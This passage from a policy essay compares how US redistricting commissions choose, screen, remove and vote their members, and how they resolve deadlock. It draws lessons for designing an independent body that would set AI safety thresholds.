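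More than 9,000 people applied for Michigan's 2021 commission, according to Hammitt and colleagues. Republicans made up 13% of them, Democrats 38.5%, and people in neither party 48.5%. Because each party gets four seats, a Republican applicant had very roughly three times a Democrat's chance of serving. Applicants declare their own affiliation under oath, so a partisan willing to lie could apply as unaffiliated, but one liar among thousands would probably not be drawn. The leaders can strike only 20 of the 200 names, although all 20 may come from the same group. The remaining weak point is the secretary of state, an elected partisan who runs both draws.

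In Arizona, legislative leaders choose four of the five redistricting commissioners from a list of 25 candidates. The rules are in the section of the Arizona Constitution titled *Senate; house of representatives; members; special session upon petition of members*. A commission that nominates judges draws up the list, with ten candidates from each major party and five from neither. Four leaders pick one member each, in turn, and those four members choose a chair from the remaining candidates. The chair may not belong to a party that already has a member.

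Each leader can pick the most loyal of ten party candidates, so the first four seats usually split two and two, and the chair decides close votes. The chair normally comes from the five unaffiliated names. The panel that chooses those five therefore has more influence than any of the leaders, and the governor appoints that panel. Before the 2021 redistricting, critics accused Governor Doug Ducey, a Republican, of filling the panel with Republicans and independents who leaned their way. Hammitt and colleagues add that Democratic leaders sued to remove two of the unaffiliated candidates and lost. In 2011, by contrast, the state supreme court heard a challenge to three nominees' qualifications and granted part of what the challengers wanted, as Bales records in *Adams v. Appellate Court Appointments*.

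Party leaders in Idaho and Washington appoint members directly, without a screened list. Washington's four legislative leaders choose one voting member each. Idaho's four leaders do the same, and the two state party chairs choose the other two members, under the Idaho Constitution's *Membership of house and senate*. Four of Idaho's six commissioners in 2021 were former legislators, according to the Idaho Association of Counties' *Redrawing of Idaho's Legislative Districts Set to Begin* (2021), and Washington's commission had a similar share.

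The order of the steps also matters. California's auditors exercise their judgment before the lottery, while Colorado starts with a lottery. A panel of retired judges draws 1,050 qualified applicants at random, picks 150 of them on merit, and fills six of the 12 seats by a second lottery. The judges choose the other six, four of them from lists that legislative leaders supply. Starting with a lottery limits a biased judge's influence, because the judge can't choose a favourite whose name wasn't drawn, but the leaders' lists weaken that protection.

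### Who may not serve

The states also exclude people with political ties, for periods that vary a good deal.

| State | Waiting period before service | Relatives | Restrictions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10 years for candidates, office-holders, party, campaign and legislative staff, lobbyists, and donors of $2,000 or more to a candidate in a year | Immediate family, including siblings and in-laws | From appointment, 10 years without elected office; 5 without appointed office, legislative staff work or lobbying |
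| Michigan | 6 years for partisan candidates and officials, party officers, political staff and lobbyists | Parents, children, step-relations and spouses | 5 years from appointment without partisan elected office in the state |
| Arizona | 3 years for candidates, most office-holders, party and campaign officers, and paid lobbyists | No rule | No public office or paid lobbying during the term and for 3 years after it |
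| Idaho | 2 years for elected officials and party officers; 1 year for lobbyists | No rule | 5 years after service without a seat in the legislature |

California's later restrictions are in its constitution, which Common Cause's *California Redistricting Law* (2019) reprints. An ordinary law, the Idaho Statutes' *Members*, sets Idaho's waiting periods, and Washington's *RCW 44.05.050* sets nearly identical ones. Loyola Law School notes that Idaho's legislature can change the state's waiting periods, so the politicians they keep out could also shorten them.

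Waiting periods before service address loyalties that a member already has, while restrictions afterwards address rewards that a member might hope for, such as a seat in a district drawn to suit them. Arizona's three-year restriction usually keeps a member out of public office for longer than California's ten-year one, because the three years begin only when the member's term ends. An Arizona commissioner's term runs until the next commission's first member takes office, about ten years later, so someone appointed in early 2021 would have to stay out of public office until about 2034. Resigning early doesn't shorten the wait, according to an opinion from the Arizona Attorney General.

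These restrictions matter little to most citizens, who never planned to run for office, but much more to politicians, who would have to choose between drawing districts and having a career in them. An initiative proposed in California in 2025 would impose the same ten-year and five-year restrictions on any legislator who votes for a redistricting map, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-015* (2025).

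### The removal of Arizona's chair

Careful appointment is of little use if a politician can remove members for decisions he or she dislikes. Arizona's Republican governor, Jan Brewer, tried to do this in 2011. The four partisan commissioners had unanimously chosen Colleen Mathis, a registered independent, as chair. Mathis then sided with the two Democrats in two 3–2 votes, one in June to hire a mapping consultant and one in October to approve draft maps. On 26 October Brewer wrote to all five commissioners, accusing them of neglect of duty and misconduct, and gave them until 8 a.m. the following Monday to reply.

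Arizona's governor may remove a commissioner for substantial neglect of duty, gross misconduct or inability to do the job, if two-thirds of the Senate agrees. On 1 November the secretary of state, acting for Brewer while she was out of the state, dismissed Mathis after finding that she had failed to conduct the commission's business in public and to adjust the draft map to meet all of the constitution's goals. He called the Senate into special session at 4:45 that afternoon, and by 6:35 it had approved the removal and adjourned. The removal needed 20 votes in the 30-member Senate and passed 21 to 6, according to Liburdi, Langhofer and Lang (2011), in *Legal Alert*.

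Senate Majority Leader Biggs defended Mathis's removal in *Majority Leader Biggs on the Removal of IRC Chair Mathis*, writing that the evidence of misconduct was overwhelming and that the commission's founders had provided for removal with such cases in mind. The Arizona Supreme Court disagreed on the law and ordered Mathis reinstated on 17 November.

In *Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission v. Brewer* (Pelander, 2012), the court rejected the governor's argument that only she and the Senate could judge whether there was cause for removal. It reasoned that voters had created the commission to take redistricting out of politics, and that judges routinely interpret terms like "neglect of duty". It read those terms narrowly, requiring neglect to be "categorical and egregious" and gross misconduct to be a wilful act that the commissioner knew or should have known was wrong. The first charge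 failed because the rule on public meetings applies only when a quorum of at least three commissioners is present, and the governor had never alleged that a quorum met in private. The second failed because the maps were still drafts. Anyone who thought the final maps unlawful could challenge them in court.

The ruling makes it fairly clear that a governor may remove a commissioner only for a specific and serious breach of duty, after notice and a chance to reply, and that a court may decide whether the stated conduct is serious enough. Disliking the commissioner's decisions is not a ground. The protection has limits, though. The court did not weigh the evidence, and it considered only the two grounds in the dismissal letter. Brewer's October letter had also accused the commission of arranging votes in advance, and Mathis would have had a much harder case to win if the dismissal had rested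 on a secret meeting of three commissioners. Although she won, she lost 16 days while the commission was collecting public comments on its maps.

Idaho has no procedure for removing commissioners, which protected two of them from the party leaders who had appointed them. In January 2012 House Speaker Lawerence Denney and the state Republican chairman tried to replace Dolores Crow and Randy Hansen, both Republicans. Denney complained that they had not done enough to protect the party. The commission's map had put him in a two-seat district with five sitting House members, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Court won't hear redistricting appeal*. The state's attorney general, also a Republican, had advised that appointers could not dismiss commissioners, according to the same newspaper's *Attorney General*. The state supreme court refused to order the replacements, and two days later the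 commission unanimously approved a new map. Commissioners evidently don't always obey the leaders who appointed them when those leaders can't punish them. But a state with no removal procedure might also struggle to remove a commissioner who took bribes.

In Michigan, ten of the commission's 13 members can vote to remove a colleague for the same kinds of misconduct as in Arizona. The secretary of state then fills the vacancy by lot from the original pool. This keeps politicians out of removal decisions, although the four members from either party can block the removal of one of their own by voting together.

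A federal threshold body probably couldn't copy Arizona's rule on removing members. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling probably also applies to other commissions that exercise executive power, which includes issuing binding rules for private companies. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts, which would limit a president's control but could delay or block the commission's decisions. The ruling concerns the president's powers, so it doesn't prevent a state from protecting the members of its own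 body.

### Choosing the members of a threshold body

An AI version would probably need two sets of seats, one for citizens and one for experts who can judge tests of AI systems. California's or Michigan's procedure could fill the citizen seats with few changes. The expert seats are harder to fill. An audit office seems a better choice than a technology agency to assemble the pool of candidates, because it doesn't run programmes to promote AI or need developers' goodwill for its other work. Auditors can check a candidate's employment record and finances, but they can't easily tell a good evaluator from a mediocre one. Whoever advises them on that would gain the kind of influence that Arizona's nominating panel has. Following Colorado's sequence would limit that influence. The office could publish minimum qualifications, draw a large group by lot from everyone who met them, and only then ask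 specialists to assess the people drawn.

Giving each developer its own strikes would be a mistake. Suppose the six companies that signed the White House accord could each strike two names from a group of 20 evaluators, as California's legislative leaders can. Together they could remove 12, and all six would have a reason to remove the strictest, whereas legislative leaders disagree about whom to strike. It would be fairer to give the industry a small joint allowance and give an equal number of strikes to someone with the opposite interest, but the public has no obvious leader to use them. It may be simplest to leave the strikes with legislative leaders of both parties and let companies object in writing, with evidence.

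A lottery could then fill the expert seats as well as the citizen seats. Santa Fe, New Mexico, does something similar for its city districts. Wang and colleagues report that the city clerk draws one resident who is a statistician, another who is a geographer or cartographer, and one for each council district. At the federal level, a lottery might only be able to produce nominees, because the US Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials with significant authority.

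The list of disqualifying interests would differ considerably from a list of political jobs. Direct shareholdings in a developer should disqualify a member who can't or won't sell them. But almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Google or Nvidia through an index fund, so the rule needs a minimum, like California's $2,000 for political donations. It should also cover a spouse's shares and job.

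Recent employment is harder to set a rule for. California's ten-year wait, if applied in December 2026, would exclude practically everyone who had ever worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, because ten years earlier OpenAI was a year old and Anthropic did not exist. A three-year wait would exclude fewer people and might still be long enough for loyalties to weaken, but technical knowledge can also go out of date in that time.

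A developer's research grant can pay for a scientist's students and computing, and the developer may decline to renew it. Long Beach, California, bars its redistricting commissioners for four years from receiving city contracts awarded without competitive bidding. A threshold body could similarly set stricter rules for money that a company awards at its discretion than for money that researchers win in an open competition with outside judges.

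Free access to models is easier to overlook. Evaluators often can't do their work without it, and a company that dislikes their findings can take it away. Michigan forbids commissioners to accept gifts worth more than $20 that might influence them, but that limit, applied literally, could exclude most people who test advanced models. It would be better to require developers by law to give qualified evaluators access, so that access would no longer be a favour.

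Developers could still influence members by promising them jobs. A ban on working for developers after service is the natural counterpart of the redistricting ban on running for office, but evaluators would give up far more than ordinary voters do, since developers offer many of the best jobs in the field. Members would probably need a salary for part of the waiting period. They might also need protection from their current employers, some of whom depend on developers' money. Michigan already forbids employers to punish anyone for serving on its redistricting commission.

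### How strict rules shrink a small pool

Each of these exclusions is reasonable, but together they could leave almost nobody eligible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 400 people who could competently judge tests for dangerous abilities. The table counts each person under the first rule that excludes them.

| Reason for exclusion | People excluded | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a developer | 160 | 240 |
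| Worked for one in the past five years | 80 | 160 |
| Receives research money from one | 60 | 100 |
| Owns shares in one, or has a close relative who works there | 20 | 80 |
| Has free access to a developer's models | 40 | 40 |
| Refuses a five-year ban on working for developers | 30 | 10 |

If only ten candidates qualify for six expert seats and politicians may strike four of them, the remaining six fill the seats without a lottery, and the politicians have in effect chosen the members. Redistricting commissions don't come close to this problem, because even 1% of Michigan's applicants would be about 90 people.

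Two changes would enlarge the pool without admitting anyone who takes a developer's money. If the law guaranteed access to models, the rule on free access would be unnecessary and 80 people would remain. If a quarter of them accepted the five-year ban, as in the table, the pool would be 20. Paying members during the waiting period might raise the share who accept to half, and the pool to 40. After four strikes, the lottery would choose six people from the remaining 36.

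Besides shrinking the pool of candidates, the strict rule could produce a panel that is independent of the companies but neither especially well informed nor neutral. People with no connection to any developer may know less about the newest systems, or may have avoided the industry because they already disapprove of it.

### European and American expert panels

The EU applies a fairly strict independence rule to a large panel with limited powers. The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the regulators who oversee general-purpose models. The European Commission selects up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of interests. The panel can formally warn the Commission's AI Office that a model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can then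 place the model under the Act's stricter rules.

With 60 part-time places, the panel can cover many specialities and do without a member who has a conflict of interest. But the Commission chooses its own advisers, so the panel's independence from companies doesn't make it independent of the Commission. The panel also has no power to set a threshold. People would have more reason to try to influence appointments to a body with that power, so strict exclusions might matter more there.

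The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, although the votes don't bind the agency. Federal law generally bars members from matters in which they have a financial interest, but the FDA can waive the bar if its need for a person's expertise outweighs the conflict. It must publish the waiver and the reasons for it. In 2007 Congress ordered the agency to cut its waiver rate by a quarter over five years. Congress dropped the limit in 2012 after complaints that it made committees harder to staff.

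Some evidence links such conflicts to how members vote. In a 2014 paper, the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed roughly 1,400 members of FDA drug committees who served between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties voted in the drug company's favour about 52% of the time, compared with 63% for members whose only ties were to that company and 84% for members who sat on its advisory board but not on a competitor's. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. These are correlations, and a company may well recruit advisers who already think highly of its products, but the gap for advisory board members is large.

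The comparison with drug committees probably doesn't show that an AI evaluator who consults for several developers is safe to appoint. A drug committee votes on one company's product, and a competitor may gain if the vote goes against it. A safety threshold applies to every developer, and all of them can benefit from a lenient one, so ties to several companies could all push a member toward leniency. Waivers would make more sense for a decision about a single company's model. A specialist with ties to that company could explain the tests to the panel and answer questions, then leave before the vote.

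### Whether citizens can judge AI risk

Filling more of the seats with ordinary citizens would ease the shortage of experts. One objection is that people chosen by lot can't judge whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon. They would have to trust whoever explained the evidence, and the most fluent explanations might come from the developers. Virginia's citizen commissioners deferred to legislators even on redistricting, which is much easier to learn.

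The usual reply is that citizens should decide how much risk is acceptable and experts should measure it. Citizens do seem capable of making that decision if they are selected well. Wang and colleagues quote a member of California's commission who compared the experience to sitting on a good jury. After hearing experts disagree, jurors decide whether a company behaved reasonably, and they aren't expected to repeat the experts' calculations.

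The division between citizens and experts is less clear in practice because the measurements are so uncertain. Suppose citizens accept a chance of catastrophe of at most one in 10,000 a year, and experts estimate the chance for a new model at between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The model passes at the low end of that range but exceeds the limit tenfold at the high end. If the experts choose which end counts, they are in effect deciding whether the model passes. The citizens would have to settle this in advance, for instance by ruling that a model must pass on the more pessimistic estimate.

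Citizen members would also need their own advisers. California applies its commissioners' conflict rules to the commission's staff as far as it can, and a threshold body would have good reason to do the same. Its citizen members would then be hiring from the same small pool of a few dozen people who were eligible for the expert seats. They would likely argue over whom to hire. Arizona's commissioners agreed unanimously on their chair but split three to two over the mapping consultant.

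## Voting rules and the balance of interests

A redistricting commission can be independent because its members have little to gain from the map, or because members with a lot to gain sit in equal numbers on opposite sides, so that neither side can draw the map alone. Commissions use screening and waiting periods to achieve the first kind of independence. The second depends mostly on the voting rule, because equal numbers mean little if one side can pass a map by winning over a single opponent.

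Seven of the thirteen states rely mainly on balance. Hawaii, Idaho, Missouri, Montana, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington give the two main parties equal numbers of seats, and the parties or their leaders choose or nominate most of the members. Arizona, California and Colorado combine balance with stricter screening. Alaska, Arkansas and Ohio don't guarantee balance.

### Cain's case against ever-stricter screening

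The political scientist Bruce Cain (2012), who had observed Arizona's first commission as a court-appointed special master, ranks commissions in *Redistricting Commissions* by how far they separate mapmaking from legislators' conflict of interest. At the first degree of separation, a state adds other people to a commission of legislators. At the second, it replaces the legislators with statewide officials, and at the third, with citizens whom legislative leaders appoint. Arizona reaches the fourth degree because its leaders must choose from a list that someone else has drawn up. California reaches the fifth because its leaders can only strike names.

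Cain thinks this kind of reform has largely succeeded in keeping legislators from drawing their own districts. He doubts that more of it would settle the quarrel between the parties, which judge a map by the seats they expect to win, and he concludes that "purity tests and careful vetting will never allay partisan doubts". A party that expects to lose seats will look for bias in the commissioners and usually find some sign of it, since most voters who register as independents lean towards one party. In 2011 California's Republicans suspected the unaffiliated commissioners of being secret Democrats and challenged the maps in court and by referendum, although Cain saw little objective evidence of serious bias.

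The next round of redistricting only partly supports Cain's argument. He feared that partisan commissions would deadlock, but California's commission adopted its 2021 maps unanimously. In Arizona, however, the chair again became the focus of a dispute, this time for siding with the Republicans on the state legislative map.

Cain would rather have the parties bargain, as they do in New Jersey. The state's congressional commission has six members from each party and a thirteenth who breaks ties. Each delegation proposes a map, the tiebreaker sets goals such as competitive seats or low partisan bias, and both delegations revise. Each has a reason to move towards these goals, because otherwise the other side's map may win. As the two maps become more alike, each party loses less if the other's map is chosen. Cain suggests that citizen commissioners could judge such a competition, with the goals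 fixed in law at least four years ahead, before anyone can tell whom they will favour.

In New Jersey's 2021 redistricting round, the tiebreaker said that both delegations had applied his standards well, and he chose the Democratic map because the Republicans had drawn the previous one. Hammitt and colleagues call this sort of decision capricious. A more charitable reading is that the bargaining had left little to decide by his standards. Even so, taking turns would be a poor way to set a safety threshold.

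### Who can block a map

If a commission of *n* members needs *k* votes to act, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block action. Some states also have a bloc rule, which requires a minimum number of votes from each defined group. If a group of *g* members must supply at least *m* votes, any *g* − *m* + 1 of its members can block action on their own.

California requires both a minimum total vote and minimum support from each group. According to Ballotpedia's *Article XXI, California Constitution*, a final map needs nine of 14 votes, including at least three from each party's five members and three from the four unaffiliated members. Any six members can therefore block a map (14 − 9 + 1). So can three members from either party (5 − 3 + 1), or two unaffiliated members (4 − 3 + 1), even if the other 12 members support it.

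The table shows the same arithmetic for other states, based on the rules that the League of Women Voters of New Mexico and Hammitt and colleagues describe.

| State | Voting members | Votes needed for a final map | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5 from each party, 4 unaffiliated | 9, including 3 from each group | 2 unaffiliated, 3 from either party, or any 6 |
| Colorado | 4 from each party, 4 unaffiliated | 8, including 2 unaffiliated | 3 unaffiliated, or any 5 |
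| Michigan | 4 from each party, 5 unaffiliated | 7, including 2 from each group | 3 from either party, 4 unaffiliated, or any 7 |
| Arizona | Usually 2 from each party and a chair from neither | 3 | Any 3 |
| Idaho | 3 from each party | 4 | Any 3 |
| Washington | 2 from each party | 3 | Any 2 |
| Missouri | 10 from each party | 14 | Any 7 |
| Virginia (Congress) | 8 legislators, 8 citizens | 12, including 6 from each group | 3 legislators or 3 citizens |

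In Idaho and Washington, either party can block a map if its members vote together, so every map requires a deal between the two. In Arizona, neither party has a veto, and the chair decides whenever the parties split, which gives the parties reason to fight over the chair's supposed leanings. Colorado's rule lies between these. A party's four members can be outvoted, but only if all eight other members agree, and the two parties can't pass a map together without two unaffiliated votes.

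The details of a rule requiring votes from particular blocs can matter more than the total number of votes required. Virginia's state Senate maps also need the votes of three of the commission's four senators, so two senators from the same party can block a map that the other 14 members support. Michigan's congressional map passed 8–5 in 2021 with two Democrats and two Republicans in favour, the minimum from each party. If one of those four had voted against it, the map would have failed despite having the required seven votes.

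Giving parties equal seats is also a choice about how much weight each group deserves. In early 2011, Democrats made up 44% of California's registered voters and Republicans 31%, according to Cain, but each party had five of the 14 seats. Unaffiliated voters were about 20% of the electorate and held 29% of the seats. This may be a sensible way to prevent one party from dominating, but it gives smaller groups more influence than proportional seats would. A body setting AI safety thresholds would also have to decide how much weight to give each group, but without registration figures for comparison.

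States also differ in which decisions require more than a simple majority. California requires nine votes for any official action, while Colorado and Michigan decide most procedural matters by simple majority and reserve stricter rules mainly for final maps. Michigan also requires at least one vote from each of its three groups to retain or dismiss paid staff or consultants. A body setting AI safety thresholds could adopt Michigan's approach, using a simple majority to update a test but requiring votes from each group to change the level of danger it will tolerate or to hire the people who run the tests.

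### What the third group adds

Hammitt and colleagues credit the large groups of unaffiliated members in California, Colorado and Michigan with much of those commissions' success. Colorado's commissions passed two of their three maps by 11 votes to one and the third unanimously. These states also screen commission members and use lotteries, so the votes don't show how much the unaffiliated members achieved by themselves.

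*Redistricting Commissions* (2021), by the campaign group RepresentUs, lists cross-party voting requirements among the rules that lower the risk of gerrymandering and gives Washington as an example. That year, Washington's commissioners negotiated in secret and reached a deal that served both parties. A federal court later found that their legislative map violated the Voting Rights Act because it lacked a district in the Yakima Valley where Latino voters could elect the candidates they preferred. The voting rule had protected each party from the other, but it did not protect Latino voters, who had no bloc of their own on the commission.

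The third group also has to be independent of the first two. New York's eight party appointees choose two more members from outside the main parties. In 2021 each side in effect picked one of them, who then joined that side.

Arizona's legislature has considered a different remedy. The Senate text would enlarge the commission to nine members, with no more than three from any party. According to the House summary, the first six members would choose the other three, and a final map would need six votes. Any four members could therefore block a map, and no chair would decide alone. But if the seats split three, three and three, the two parties could pass a map over the objections of all three unaffiliated members, which Colorado's bloc rule prevents.

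### Which groups would balance a threshold body

AI thresholds have no natural pair of opponents comparable to the two rival parties in redistricting. A lenient threshold might put millions of people at slightly greater risk, but few of them would have reason to spend even a week opposing it. A developer, by contrast, could lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a three-month delay.

Public hearings wouldn't necessarily correct this. California's commission held 34 public meetings for its 2011 maps. Cain cites a student's study of 17 commission meetings, in which 99 of the 123 people who testified had ties to interest groups and another 12 were local officials.

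#### Developers and civil society

The obvious grouping sets developers against civil society organisations, with unaffiliated members between them. If the body copied California's numbers, any three of the five developer members could block a threshold. Where no limit yet exists, blocking one could leave companies free to carry on, so the veto would help developers more than their opponents. Colorado's numbers would be safer, because the four developer members would need an ally to block a threshold. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits bodies that write voluntary technical standards, similarly lets no single interest category hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards.

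The voting rule could also let a simple majority tighten a threshold but require votes from every group to loosen one. Developers could fairly object that this would make mistakes hard to correct, since a badly designed test could hold up a harmless system until their opponents agreed to change the test.

Choosing the members would be harder than choosing the voting rule. Developers could elect their own representatives, but civil society has no membership list to define who could vote. A trade union may care a lot about jobs and little about the threshold for biological weapons. A group that fears catastrophe may have the opposite priorities, and some organisations take developers' money. Whoever decided which organisations counted as civil society would largely determine how strict its representatives were.

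#### Rival developers

Competing developers may not check each other as competing parties do, because each developer's position would depend on how its next model scored. Suppose a test scores dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and three companies' next models would score 80, 60 and 50. All three can accept a threshold of 90, because it affects none of them. A threshold of 70 would delay only the leader, and the other two could outvote it. But if the leader already has the required safeguards, it may prefer a threshold of 40, which would barely affect it and would delay both rivals. The companies would argue, but they might still settle on 90, no matter how dangerous a model that scored 80 was.

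If the six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 had one vote each and a threshold needed a two-thirds majority of four votes, any three could block it. The three with the most to lose would probably change with each generation of models. Companies without a seat, including new competitors, could be bound by rules their established rivals wrote.

Rivals would be more useful as critics. A company's engineers are well placed to notice that a competitor's preferred test is too easy to pass. Cain's version of the New Jersey system could use this knowledge by having companies propose tests and criticise each other's, while disinterested members choose among them. But New Jersey's two delegations want opposite things, whereas developers might all propose lenient tests. Somebody else would then have to propose a strict one. A publicly funded advocate could do this, much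 as many US states pay for a consumer advocate to represent households when an electricity company asks its regulator for higher prices.

#### Technical fields and affected groups

A third possibility is to seat specialists in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity alongside people a failure would harm. Professional societies could nominate the specialists. These groups have different knowledge but not necessarily opposed interests, and a bloc rule could give cybersecurity specialists a veto over a threshold for biological weapons. Virginia deals with a similar problem by requiring extra votes from senators for the Senate map and from delegates for the House map. This gives a veto to the legislators who know most about each map, but they also have the most at stake in it. The same could easily be true of AI specialists with ties to developers.

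The affected group would be easier to identify for some dangers than for others. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies would suffer much of the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and they have the money and staff to argue for a strict threshold. They are also developers' customers and may want the most capable systems for their own defence, but they come closer than anyone else to being an organised opposition. A pandemic would affect almost everyone, so no smaller group could claim to speak for its victims. A lottery among citizens may be the fairest way to fill the seats for those affected, though the citizens chosen would represent the public only loosely.

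### Whether interested people should vote

One reason not to give interests seats on a commission at all is that bargaining suits things people can divide. Two parties can split a state's districts and both be fairly satisfied. Cain aims for a "reasonably imperfect" map that a broad range of people can live with for a decade, and many maps would meet that standard. But if one side believes a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and the other believes it happens at 90, a threshold of 75 is a fair compromise that may still be unsafe. Compromise makes much more sense for deciding how much risk to accept in return for a system's benefits than for deciding whether a test detects the ability it is supposed to detect.

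Cain would reply that interests can remain even when they have no seats. He points out that most redistricting consultants have worked for one party or the other, and that technical staff can steer commissioners by choosing which options to present. On a threshold body without developer members, an evaluator or adviser whose ties to the companies were missed in screening could still bring in the companies' views. Members can discount an argument from a declared representative more easily than one from a supposedly neutral expert whose interests they don't know.

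The case for letting developers speak openly is stronger than the case for letting them vote. The FDA's drug committees usually include an industry representative who joins the discussion but has no vote. On Washington's redistricting commission, by contrast, the four party appointees vote and the chair does not. The appointees elect the chair by at least three votes, according to the Washington State Legislature's text. The FDA's arrangement seems the better model for a body that sets AI safety thresholds, with a nonvoting public advocate to argue against the developers.

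The voting members could be six citizens and six screened experts. Setting a threshold might require eight votes, including at least four from citizens. Any three citizens could then block a threshold, as could any five members. Even if all six experts agreed, they would need four citizens to set one, and six citizens in agreement would still need two experts.

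## What happens when members cannot agree

If a threshold body needed votes from both its citizens and its experts, either group could block a decision, so the law would have to specify a default outcome that takes effect when members cannot agree. The default matters even when members agree, because each of them can compare every proposal with it. Redistricting commissions have tested several kinds of default.

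### Tie-breakers in New Jersey

New Jersey's separate commissions for congressional and state legislative districts can both use a tie-breaker. In 2021 the 12 party appointees on the congressional commission couldn't agree on a thirteenth member. Each side submitted a name, and the state supreme court picked John Wallace, a retired justice. On 22 December he voted with the six Democrats to pass their map 7–6, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey enacts new congressional map* (2021).

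The Republicans sued over the tie-breaking member's stated reason for choosing the Democratic map, that it was the Democrats' turn, and on 4 January the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2022) asked him to explain his choice more fully. A week later he gave a different reason, that the Democratic map had done better on his team's statistical tests of partisan fairness. He had ignored the results because neither delegation had used those tests, but he now wrote that he should have counted them. The court's ruling, *In the Matter of Establishment of Congressional Districts*, dismissed the case without relying on either reason because the Republicans had not claimed that the map itself was unlawful.

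A tie-breaker in New Jersey can therefore choose a lawful map for almost any reason. Wallace's first reason, which amounted to taking turns, would also set a bad precedent for bargaining. If the parties expected to take turns, the party whose turn it was would have no reason to moderate its map, and the other would gain little by moderating its own.

New Jersey's commission for state legislative districts has five members from each party, and the chief justice appoints an eleventh. In 1981, 1991, 2001 and 2011, the eleventh member voted for one party's map. But in February 2022, the commission passed a compromise map 9–2. Carchman, the retired judge who served as the eleventh member, describes the negotiations in *Legislative Apportionment in New Jersey 2022* (2024). He announced his standards in advance, and his team scored the parties' drafts against them. In the final week, the delegations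 were close to a deal but stuck. They settled after Carchman gave them one hour to agree or hand in rival maps, and warned them that neither side would like his decision.

The chief justice appointed Carchman in October 2021, almost five months before the deadline, whereas earlier tie-breakers had only a month. Donald Stokes, the tie-breaker in 1981 and 1991, blamed his late appointment for the lack of a compromise in 1981, so the extra time may well have helped. But Carchman also credits two party chairmen who trusted each other, and one agreement after four failures is weak evidence for any single cause. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a map is lawful. The state's courts struck down the maps that the first two commissions agreed on, in the 1960s and 1970s, but upheld all four that a tie-breaker decided. Carchman attributes this partly to the law becoming clearer in the meantime.

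### Court-drawn maps in Virginia

In Virginia, a court draws the maps if the commission fails. On 8 October 2021, the commission's eight Democrats and eight Republicans split evenly on whether to start from a Republican map for the state House and a Democratic one for the state Senate. *Commission Adjourns with No Maps* (2021), by the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP), reports that a Democratic co-chair and two colleagues then walked out, leaving too few members to continue. Two proposals for the congressional map failed on party-line votes later that month, according to *Redistricting Rundown* by Democracy Docket, a news site aligned with the Democrats.

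Some Democrats feared this outcome because the legislature had appointed most of the justices while Republicans controlled it. The Democrats' legislation reduced the danger by requiring the court to hire one expert nominated by each party. Democracy Docket's *State of Virginia* records that the court rejected the Republicans' first three nominees, all political operatives. The court then appointed Bernard Grofman, nominated by the Democrats, and Sean Trende, nominated by the Republicans. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Redistricting Appointment Order* (2021) gave the two men 30 days to propose one map for each legislative chamber and one for Congress, and barred them from consulting the parties.

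In *Redistricting maps*, Grofman and Trende (2021) report that they agreed on almost everything at the start and settled the rest by discussion. They drew the districts largely without knowing where legislators lived. Apart from checking that minority voters could elect their preferred candidates, they looked at the partisan effect only at the end. On 28 December the Supreme Court of Virginia (2021) announced that it had approved the maps unanimously. The maps put half of the 140 state legislators in a district with a colleague, according to VPAP's *2021 Redistricting Timeline*.

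Two experts from opposite sides had done in weeks what 16 commissioners could not, and Election Law Blog suggested that the method might be worth considering more generally. Their task was easier because neither had a seat to protect and Virginia law specified the criteria. They were also lucky, or well chosen, because the court's order required them to settle disputes by good-faith compromise but had no procedure for disputes they couldn't settle.

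### New York's return to the legislature

New York's ten commissioners need seven votes to recommend a map. On 3 January 2022 they sent the legislature two maps, one from each party's side, and the legislature rejected both. The commission then had 15 days to submit a second plan. On 24 January it announced it was deadlocked, and the Democratic majorities in the legislature passed their own maps, which the governor signed on 3 February.

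New York's constitution didn't let the legislature act if the redistricting commission failed. In 2021 voters rejected an amendment that would have allowed this, but the legislature then passed an ordinary law to the same effect. On 27 April 2022 the state's highest court struck down the congressional and state Senate maps. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *In the Matter of Tim Harkenrider, et al. v. Kathy Hochul*, wrote that accepting them would let partisans hand the job to the legislature merely by "engineering a stalemate". Five of the seven judges agreed that the legislature had broken the required procedure.

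New York Democrats had an incentive to deadlock. Sean Trende, who had just helped draw Virginia's maps, testified that the congressional map passed by the Democratic legislature would probably cut the number of Republican seats from eight to four. A court-appointed special master drew the replacement, and Republicans won 11 of the 26 seats in November 2022. Democrats would probably have done better with a compromise, but they seem to have expected the legislature's map to stand.

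Defenders of the legislature's maps objected that the ruling let the minority party's commissioners derail the process by refusing to take part. The objection is fair, because the minority party may gain by stalling if a court draws the map after a deadlock, just as the majority party gains if the legislature draws it. DiFiore replied that courts could order commissioners to do their job and that legislative leaders might be able to replace those who refused.

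Voters later asked for such an order, and in December 2023 the same court ruled 4–3 that the commission still had to produce its second plan, according to BTPM's *New York's high court orders congressional district maps to be redrawn* (2023). The order ended the commission's deadlock two years late. Nine of the ten commissioners agreed on a plan in February 2024, but the legislature rejected it and passed a slightly different version, according to Democracy Docket's *New York Democrats Pass New Congressional Map*.

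### Late maps in Washington and new members in Idaho

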